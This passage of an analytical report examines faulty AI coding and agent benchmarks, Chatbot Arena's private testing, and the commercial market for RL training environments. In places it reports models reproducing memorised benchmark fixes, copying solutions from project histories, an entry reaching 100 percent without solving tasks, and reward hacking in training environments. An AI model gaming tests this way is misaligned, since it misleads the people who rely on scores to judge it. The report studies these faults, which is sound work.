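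OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each one. The reviewers flagged 61.1 percent for tests that could reject valid solutions (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, *Veritas*, 2026). OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks and drew the final 500 from the rest.

Scores rose quickly at first. The open-weight model that Pan and colleagues trained in 2024 solved 20.6 percent of the tasks, and a year later the best systems solved about three-quarters. But in the six months before February 2026, the top score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. A benchmark is called saturated when the best systems have little room left to improve on it. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

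### Correct fixes that failed the tests

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent) had material faults.

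In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests accepted only fixes written in a particular way. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covered only one bug, so models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

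The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, which are more likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of all 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect agent would score 83.6 percent, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. The other 362 tasks are unlikely to have tests that are much too strict, because o3 solved them consistently. Their tests could still be too lenient, but OpenAI did not design its audit to detect that.

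### Fixes the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the description and the fix.

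GPT-5 had the answers during these conversations and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for leaks. The examples show that the models had almost certainly seen some of the solutions. However, OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model remembered, so we can't tell from the audit how many points of a score came from memory.

Overly strict tests lower scores and memorised fixes raise them, but the two errors do not simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the human fix also knows the function name that an unfair test requires. Once several models can solve nearly all the fair tasks, their ranking depends increasingly on the unfair ones, which favour the model that saw more of the benchmark in training. OpenAI gave this as its reason for abandoning the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI competes with those developers,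 but outsiders have also lost confidence in the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

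An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and AI agents investigated them by running the tests and reading the code. A researcher then made the final decision and counted 200 as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the count at 249. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so both counts could be too low.

Models can pass some broken tasks. If 249 tasks were broken and 482 were sound, the best model, which solved 587 tasks (80.3 percent), must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers thought the main fault in about 69 tasks was that the tests checked too little, which makes a task easier to pass. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 tasks with unfair tests or misleading descriptions. It may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements, or the reviewers may have called some tasks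 broken that were merely hard.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, and others had independently reached similar conclusions about the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable and that its author wrote to the maintainers but got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

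### Wrong work that passes

Verifiers that accept bad work have received at least as much attention. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies of SWE-bench. In one, researchers read 251 patches from an early agent and found that 12.75 percent had passed despite being incorrect. In the other, an average of 7.8 percent of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong.

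In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate. They had language models write slightly wrong versions of each human fix, kept the ones that still passed the official tests, and then generated new tests to catch them. They produced stronger tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the official tests, 2,184 (19.8 percent) failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it from first place to fifth.

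Some of those rejections may be unfair. In the paper's main example, a fix has to pass a database password to another program, and 25 patches failed because they did not handle passwords that were numbers instead of text. The human fix handles them, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention them. OpenAI's auditors might have objected to that test because it checks something the description left out. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that were too closely tied to the human fix, but 19.8 percent is probably still nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

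Error rates also depend on which patches researchers count. *UTBoost* (2025) found that 92 of 584 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified (15.7 percent) were wrong. But when Yu and colleagues rescored the four leading agents with UTBoost's tests, the agents' scores fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. The 584 patches were therefore probably only for the few tasks whose tests UTBoost had improved, in which case the error rate across all passing patches would be much lower.

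Agent benchmarks outside coding have similar faults. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found that seven had scoring methods that could misjudge an agent's work. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer service, an agent that did nothing scored 38 percent, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some customers ask for things the airline does not allow, and the scoring method could not distinguish a proper refusal from no response. Loose checks also inflated scores by 31 percentage points on KernelBench, which tests the ability to write code for graphics chips.

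By November 2026 Zhang and colleagues had checked the official verifiers of six newer benchmarks. They ran correct solutions, empty attempts and damaged solutions through each verifier and recorded which ones it misjudged.

| Benchmark | Tasks checked | Faulty tasks | Confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 57 (39%) | A near miss passes, or an empty attempt passes the database check |
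| DeepSWE (coding) | 106 | 36 (34%) | The human fix gets full marks with a piece missing |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional software) | 82 | 27 (33%) | A wrong solution passes or a correct one fails |
| MCP-Atlas (use of online tools) | 500 | 72 (14%) | The AI judge changes its verdict on an identical answer |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 66 | 6 (9%) | A corrupted output passes |
| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 70 | 3 (4%) | A corrupted output passes |

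The percentages measure how many tasks have a weakness, not how many verdicts on real agents are wrong. An agent might never submit the human fix with exactly one piece missing, so the DeepSWE result does not imply that a third of passes are wrong. The weaknesses matter more when developers train on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues also mention a demonstration in which an entry scored 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks.

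Most of the faults these audits found make tests too lenient, but *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found successes marked as failures. It examined 150 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites and desktop programs, all of which five benchmarks had scored as failed. Two AI models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The agent had succeeded in 10.7 percent of attempts, and the task was broken in another 4.7 percent. The combined rate was 15.3 percent (confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0). It ranged from zero in 24 attempts on WorkArena, which checks database records, to 21.7 percent on both WebArena and AssistantBench. The audit sampled only recorded failures, so it could not find work that the benchmarks had wrongly accepted.

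Both kinds of error can be combined in a simple formula. If a benchmark reports a success rate *s*, a fraction *a* of its passes are wrong and a fraction *b* of its failures are wrong, the true success rate is

*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*.

If 10 percent of passes and 15 percent of failures were wrong, an agent with a reported score of 40 percent would have solved 45 percent of the tasks, and one with a score of 80 percent would have solved 75 percent. The benchmark would show a gain of 40 points when the true gain was 30. In reality, the error rates change as agents improve, because broken tasks make up a growing share of those they still fail.

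### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type any request they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, so there is no fixed list of tasks and no verifier. The operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each opponent, much like chess ratings. A 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the votes between the two.

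*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model at once and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed their own model less often than they expected.

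Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result. Cohere submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. With that much random variation, the highest of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differed in quality. In the text, they describe a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from testing 10.

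LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differ. It estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the bias disappears as new votes come in. It also notes that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error.

LMArena is right that new votes remove the part of a high score that came from luck, but new votes do not remove real differences between versions. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them on the leaderboard. LMArena thinks it is useful to help a company find its best version. Singh and colleagues worry that the winning version may suit Arena's voters without being better at anything else. Neither side's data show how often that happens.

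Companies also gain data from the contests, because a developer that hosts its own model receives a real user request each time the model takes part. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34 percent of a day's contests, compared with 3.3 percent for the start-up Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users.

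LMArena also argues that open models received 40.9 percent of the votes and that the critics left out models such as Llama. But the paper counts open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which received 8.9 percent. The two categories total 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues tested the value of this data by training a model on different mixtures. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. That is a reasonable objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows how a company could improve on Arena-style requests without improving much in general.

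Arena also withdrew models from its comparisons without notice. Singh and colleagues identified 205 that it had almost stopped showing to users, although it listed only 47 as retired.

LMArena denied giving anyone preferential treatment. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena (2025) revised its leaderboard policy that May. It did not accept the critics' main demand, to publish the score of every version tested.

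### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A saturated benchmark cannot show how much better a new model is, and a new, harder benchmark has no scores for older models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), written for Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, connects 38 benchmarks through models tested on several of them. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and excludes any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

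Their method gives each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*ᵦ and a slope αᵦ. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Only differences between capability and difficulty matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test.

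GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65. Suppose a later model reached 3.20, and all three took two benchmarks, each with a slope of 3.

| Model | Easier benchmark (difficulty 2) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 57% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 26% |
| Later model | 97% | 65% |

The two steps in capability are almost equal, as the combined scale shows. Progress appears to slow on the easier benchmark, from 31 points to 9, because the test is running out of difficult tasks, and to speed up on the harder one, from 20 points to 39.

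Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate seemed to increase in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is close to the doubling they were looking for, but on average their method also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time in simulated data that had none.

Flaws in the individual benchmarks carry over to the combined scale. The formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model can score 100 percent. If a sixth of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, scores level off near 83 percent, and a better model will look no more capable than its predecessor on that benchmark. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that did not use the same harness for every model, and the ARC-AGI-3 results showed that the harness can make a large difference.

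Combining benchmarks reduces errors that are unrelated to one another, such as a lucky run on one test, but does much less to reduce errors that shift every score in the same direction. If newer models have seen more of every public benchmark during training, all their scores will be somewhat too high, and some of that excess will appear as progress on the combined scale.

A single number also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues suggest that the companies have optimised for different skills. The ranking therefore depends on which benchmarks are chosen. It also depends on how they are divided, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

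### What the remedies cost

Held-out tests offer the most direct protection against memorisation. OpenAI now wants developers to invest in tests like its own GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work. It admits this takes a lot of resources. Outsiders also can't reproduce a score or look for faults in a private test, so they have to trust its owner.

For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from real businesses and ran eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, making 640 attempts in total. The best combination succeeded in 38.8 percent of its attempts. Running each combination 80 times reduces the effect of luck, but a single faulty task could still lower every model's score by up to ten percentage points, and nobody outside the company can check the tasks for faults.

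Renewing tasks regularly also makes memorisation harder, and the owner can publish each set after using it. But each year's scores then come from a different test, which made the drop from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 hard to interpret. New tasks can also introduce new faults, as they did in SWE-bench Pro. On Chatbot Arena, which receives new requests every day, some developers still see far more of them than others.

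Tasks that use the live internet change over time, even if no one intends it. Dong and colleagues examined 23 AssistantBench failures and found that five came from broken tasks, with causes such as search engines that no longer worked or pages that asked users to prove they were human. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is released. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it also gives developers a fixed target, and a frozen copy of the web becomes less realistic every year.

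Independent runs address a different problem, which is developers choosing conditions that flatter their own models. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety tested every model with the same simple harness. Like ARC Prize's standard harness, this makes the comparison fairer but cannot fix a faulty task. Independent testers also make their own changes. Epoch AI runs only the 484 SWE-bench Verified tasks that work on its computers, and it substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade are not directly comparable.

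Version numbers make such changes visible. Gym's designers promised a new one whenever an environment changed, and Dong and colleagues recommend the same for tasks, environments and scoring programs. After each correction, someone must rerun the older models to keep their scores comparable with new ones. This costs money and may be impossible if a company has withdrawn the models. Corrections can also change how methods rank, as happened when an audit cited in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) repaired database questions and their reference answers.

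However, one careful review before release isn't enough. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that SWE-bench Verified still had problems after three experts had examined every task. The paper proposes automated checks of a benchmark's instructions, environment and scoring before release. AI agents have reduced the work these checks require, as OpenAI's second audit showed, but the 49-task difference between that audit's two counts suggests that people are still needed.

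*Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software and prove mathematically that it works, lets agents challenge its tasks. If an agent proves that no program could meet a task's requirements, this counts as evidence of a fault in the task rather than a failure by the agent. A machine checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent or the benchmark's creators. This only works when the requirements are written in formal logic, and a normal bug report is far too vague for that.

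Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. Its owner would publish audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score that counts only the tasks that appear sound. This seems the easiest improvement to make to a public benchmark, and readers could see how far a ranking depends on disputed tasks. The owner of a held-out test could publish the audit results without revealing the tasks, but readers would have to trust those results as well.

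### Benchmarks that outsiders cannot inspect

Nearly all of these error rates come from benchmarks whose tasks, verifiers or records of agents' attempts are public. Auditors choose popular benchmarks rather than a random sample, and they often start an audit because a score looks suspicious, so the average benchmark may have a higher or lower error rate.

Private benchmarks may be better than public ones, because their owners can hire experts to write tasks from scratch instead of adapting old bug reports. They may also be worse, because rivals and graduate students can't check the tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro covered only the 731 public tasks, so it doesn't show whether the tasks drawn from private code have the same faults. Public audits also can't find faults in the internal tests that companies use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

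## Market data and interviews on who gains from open environments

If environments affect who wins a race, developers should be willing to pay for them. In December 2016 Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI*, that environments and computation were AI's "new strategic battleground". An agent needs somewhere to act, whereas a program that labels photographs can learn from a fixed dataset. Clark therefore expected the key advantage to be the ability to obtain and create many rich environments, which he thought explained why Facebook, DeepMind and Microsoft had been turning games such as StarCraft and Minecraft into research platforms. He worked for OpenAI and was announcing its Universe platform in the same issue, so he had a reason to talk up environments.

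Clark's prediction about computation soon proved right, but his prediction about environments took longer. For several years the largest gains came from language models that learned from static text, the kind of data he expected to matter less. Barber and Denain trace the current demand for environments to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that practised on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out that developers could take text from the internet but have to build most RL tasks from scratch. Every platform on Clark's list was free or about to be, whereas most of the environment companies Kourabi and Patel describe keep their work closed and sell it to laboratories under exclusive contracts.

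### What laboratories pay

Barber and Denain held calls with nine people and got written answers from nine more. They worked at environment start-ups, leading laboratories and "neolabs", newer developers such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Anonymity probably made them franker, but readers can't check who said what. Some respondents run companies that sell environments and gain if buyers think high prices are normal.

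| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Published estimate from SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, in rare cases $20,000 | Several interviewees |
| One contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter | A founder and a neolab researcher |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price | Two founders, independently |

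These prices are rough. Nathan Lambert, who visited most of China's leading laboratories in spring 2026, writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that he had heard of American laboratories paying more than $10 million for a single environment. That is over thirty times the price of the Slack copy. The purchases probably include different things, since one may be only the software and another may include hundreds of tasks and the experts' time.

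Even the ordinary prices look high compared with the 4.5 cents per task that *SWE-Factory* reports for mining public code. A laboratory that pays $200 or more presumably wants something that public bug reports lack. It may want tasks in accounting or law, which only a professional can write. It may also be paying for protection against reward hacking, which interviewees named most consistently as the sign of a good environment. One founder said achieving this protection takes "many many iterations".

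A high price doesn't guarantee quality. A lab researcher complained that some suppliers have AI write copies of websites that are too buggy to use for training. Another founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was the hard part.

The price of exclusivity is the most direct evidence that developers care about their rivals. If a task costs $1,000 when anyone can buy it and $4,500 when one laboratory gets it alone, the buyer is paying $3,500 to keep it from others. This fits the race model of Mladenovic and colleagues, in which a developer cares about its distance from its best rival. But the seller also needs compensation for lost customers, and the exclusive price is roughly what it would earn from four or five ordinary sales. A buyer will sign only if exclusivity is worth at least the extra $3,500 to it. Other laboratories may value exclusivity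 less and would buy the cheaper version or nothing.

Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Interviewees wanted a model to solve a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one interviewee would consider dropping a task once the pass rate reached about 70 percent. A task that has become too easy for a leading laboratory may still be useful for training a smaller developer's weaker model. The laboratory would lose little by releasing such tasks, unless they reveal what it is training for. The software around the tasks stays useful for longer. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, which it can reuse for future models.

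The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. This is the largest reported budget, but the report doesn't show what Anthropic actually spent. Barber and Denain compare it with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was forecast to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. $1 billion would be about 5 percent of that sum, though the two companies differ in size. Both of Clark's battlegrounds are real, but computation is much more expensive.

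### Suppliers' revenue

Mercor, which started in 2023 with recruiting software, now supplies training data and expert labour to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent came from model developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) takes these figures from a financial document that The Information described.

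Mercor's half-year revenue of $614 million shows how much developers will pay for training material, but most of it may have nothing to do with environments. Mercor mainly finds lawyers, doctors and other professionals to judge models' answers and write tasks, and it pays them about two-thirds of what it earns. It announced its purchase of Deeptune, a company that builds environments, on 9 July, after the half-year ended. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications and was already selling environments to leading laboratories and to Mercor itself. Mercor's revenue therefore probably includes some environment sales, but nobody outside the company knows how many.

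Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, explained the purchase by saying that the constraint on training had shifted to "the environments themselves". Foody had invested his own money in Deeptune less than four months earlier, largely with a purchase in mind. He therefore has a strong commercial interest in this view, but it still suggests where Mercor expects to grow.

Specialist environment companies look much smaller than Mercor. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Bespoke Labs, which sells both training data and environments, had raised $40 million by July, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*. The same article reports that the valuation of AfterQuery, a data supplier, rose from $300 million in April to $3.2 billion in September. Such valuations are investors' bets on future sales, so they are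 weak evidence of present demand. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75 percent of the market, but this appears to cover training data as a whole. The market for environments alone seems to have many small sellers and a few very large buyers.

That gives the buyers bargaining power. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, and that it wants many suppliers so that environments become interchangeable and cheap. This is the complement strategy from the buyer's side, since cheaper environments make models cheaper to improve. Anthropic can pursue it without releasing anything. Laboratories have also been building more environments themselves, which keeps their priorities secret and avoids paying a supplier's profit margin.

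### What the sponsors of free platforms sell

The main sponsors of open environments earn their money elsewhere.

| Sponsor | What it gives away | What it sells or seeks |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | NeMo Gym, with environments and datasets | AI chips, which every training run needs |
| Hugging Face | OpenEnv, and a public site for sharing environments | Paid hosting and computing, and more developers on its site |
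| Meta | OpenEnv, jointly with Hugging Face | Advertising and its own AI products, plus outside work that fits its software |
| Prime Intellect | An environment hub, 365,000 tasks and the INTELLECT-3 weights | Computing power and hosted training |

None of them depends on selling tasks, so they lose little revenue by giving tasks away. Kourabi and Patel describe Prime Intellect as an exception among environment companies because it publishes its work. It has also paid bounties to outsiders for new environments, including some built on well-known benchmarks and textbook questions.

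Several sponsors also have a stake in the private market. Meta invested in Scale AI, once one of the largest data suppliers, in 2025. Other laboratories then mostly stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to have access to the data they valued most. Nvidia was considering an investment in Mercor in August 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Mercor sits on the committee that runs OpenEnv.

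A company like Mercor can both support an open standard and charge for the tasks that run on it, because a shared interface makes private tasks easier to sell. Nvidia gains whether a laboratory trains on free tasks or expensive ones. The sponsors have a much clearer interest in an open interface than in open tasks, and a free collection could stop growing if it stopped bringing customers to its sponsor.

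### Have open tasks made smaller developers competitive?

INTELLECT-3 is the best-known attempt. Prime Intellect published the model in November 2025, together with its training software and environments. The company started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and trained it further on 512 Nvidia H200 chips for about two months. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the computing would cost about $1.8 million. INTELLECT-3 scored higher than Z.ai's own finished version of GLM-4.5-Air on public tests of mathematics and programming.

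A small company can therefore compete in the last stage of training if somebody else has paid for the earlier ones. The environments' contribution is harder to determine, because INTELLECT-3 was also trained to imitate worked solutions before RL began. The published comparison used exam questions and programming puzzles, which provide little evidence of how well a model handles long jobs such as repairing a large program. Some of these tests also have the problems with memorised answers that Wu and colleagues found.

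Newer open-weight models are stronger, but an open-weight model need not have learned from open environments. Dagher describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as within reach of the leading American models. Huxiu puts Moonshot's value at $50 billion, so it is not a small developer, and it may have bought private environments. DeepSeek's V3.2 is a better example of what developers can do with public material. DeepSeek trained it partly on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, which Kourabi and Patel mention as a sign of how far automated pipelines can go. Other developers could mine the same site, though few could match DeepSeek's engineering or computing power.

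Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, trained their own competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. According to Kourabi and Patel, their advantage was data from their own users. Their success is encouraging for small developers but doesn't support the case for open tasks, because a newcomer has no users to learn from.

Mercor trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 1,928 tasks written by specialists and tested it on a separate benchmark of 480. The share of tasks it solved on a single attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). At the prices that Barber and Denain collected, 1,928 tasks would cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million. Mercor sells such tasks and reported the result itself. It gives no comparison with free tasks, which might have produced some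 of the same gain. A fair test would be to train two copies of one model, one on open tasks and the other on the same number of private tasks, and compare them on tasks from a third source.

Free tasks can also cost money to repair. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that develops its own models, released the environments for MiMo v2.6. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, say that two-thirds of these environments leaked information through the projects' version histories. CMLKevin and Sun want to audit environments for Chinese laboratories and are looking for donors, so they benefit if the problem looks serious. However, others can easily check for such leaks because Xiaomi published the environments.

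### American suppliers and Chinese laboratories

In August 2026 Forbes reported that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. On 11 November an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine suppliers, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and AfterQuery, to work for Chinese laboratories. If anyone who can pay can buy private environments, secrecy protects American developers less than exclusive contracts might suggest.

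EconoTimes, which summarises both reports, cautions that the $500 million covers data labelling in general and that ChinaTalk did not show that all nine companies sold environments. The most specific finding is that Mercor appears to have sold software engineering environments to Alibaba, according to data that ChinaTalk reviewed. Kourabi and Patel had written in January that they believed Surge was selling environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these "played a huge part" in improving two of those companies' models. Later articles repeat this belief without adding evidence for it.

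The $500 million estimate is also weak. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes after hearing it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Roko's Basilisk, another newsletter, cites the Forbes article as saying that Chinese laboratories provided about 2 percent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter and at least $50 million a year of AfterQuery's. If Mercor's 2 percent share held for the whole half-year, it would come to about $12 million, or $25 million over a full year. The two companies would then account for about $75 million together, and more than $400 million would have to come from Chinese spending at Surge, Turing and others.

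A Chinese estimate is hard to reconcile with this. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's core budget for high-end training data at between one and two billion yuan (roughly $150 million to $300 million). Either that figure leaves out purchases from abroad or one of the estimates is wrong.

Researchers at Chinese laboratories, however, told Lambert that the data they could buy was relatively poor and that it was often better to build environments in-house. ByteDance and Alibaba can have their own labelling teams do some of this work. Chinese laboratories may buy some environments and build most of them. The researchers may also have preferred not to discuss purchases with an American visitor.

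Chinese suppliers are growing quickly, with mixed results. UniPat, which is less than a year old, was reportedly seeking about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. Huxiu gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a job. These prices are for records of people's work, so they aren't directly comparable with American prices for tasks. A later Huxiu article describes a five-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5 percent of the data was careful work and the rest was padding. Large buyers now test whether each supplier's data improves a model, and permanently drop those whose data doesn't.

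Mercor evidently expects more business in Asia. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office there, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients. The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI have criticised Mercor's sales to Chinese customers, but both companies compete with Mercor. Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that it was helping to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

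Dagher wants the US government to bar American companies from selling training data and environments to listed Chinese developers. His rule would exempt environments that anyone can download, partly because American law protects published information. If these public environments were nearly as good as private ones, Chinese laboratories could switch to them and the ban would achieve little. The ban would therefore work best if private environments are much better, and in that case free platforms do less to help smaller developers catch up.

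### What a free task saves

Free tasks matter less when a developer can't get enough chips to train on them. Lambert found that all the Chinese laboratories he visited wanted more Nvidia chips and considered the shortage a limit on their progress. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all access to computing abroad.

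For a developer that can get chips, the benefit depends on how much it spends on computing for each task. If a task costs *P* to buy and *K* in computing to train on, a free task of equal quality saves *P*/(*P* + *K*) of the total. The first row below uses the estimate by Mechanize that Barber and Denain cite. The second assumes a small developer that spends a tenth as much.

| Computing cost per task | Saving on a $200 task | Saving on a $2,000 task |
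|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | 8% | 45% |
| $240 | 45% | 89% |

Free environments therefore save a larger share of costs for developers that train on a small scale, which supports the claim that they make entry easier. They do much less to reduce the cost of competing with a leading laboratory. The first row may understate the savings, because Mechanize sells environments and a high estimate of computing costs makes its prices look modest.

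The calculation also assumes that free tasks are as good as paid ones. If a fifth of the free tasks are broken, a laboratory spending $2,400 on computing per task wastes an average of $480, more than the price of a cheap private task, while a developer spending $240 wastes only $48. Rich laboratories therefore have a good reason to keep buying tasks even when free ones are plentiful.

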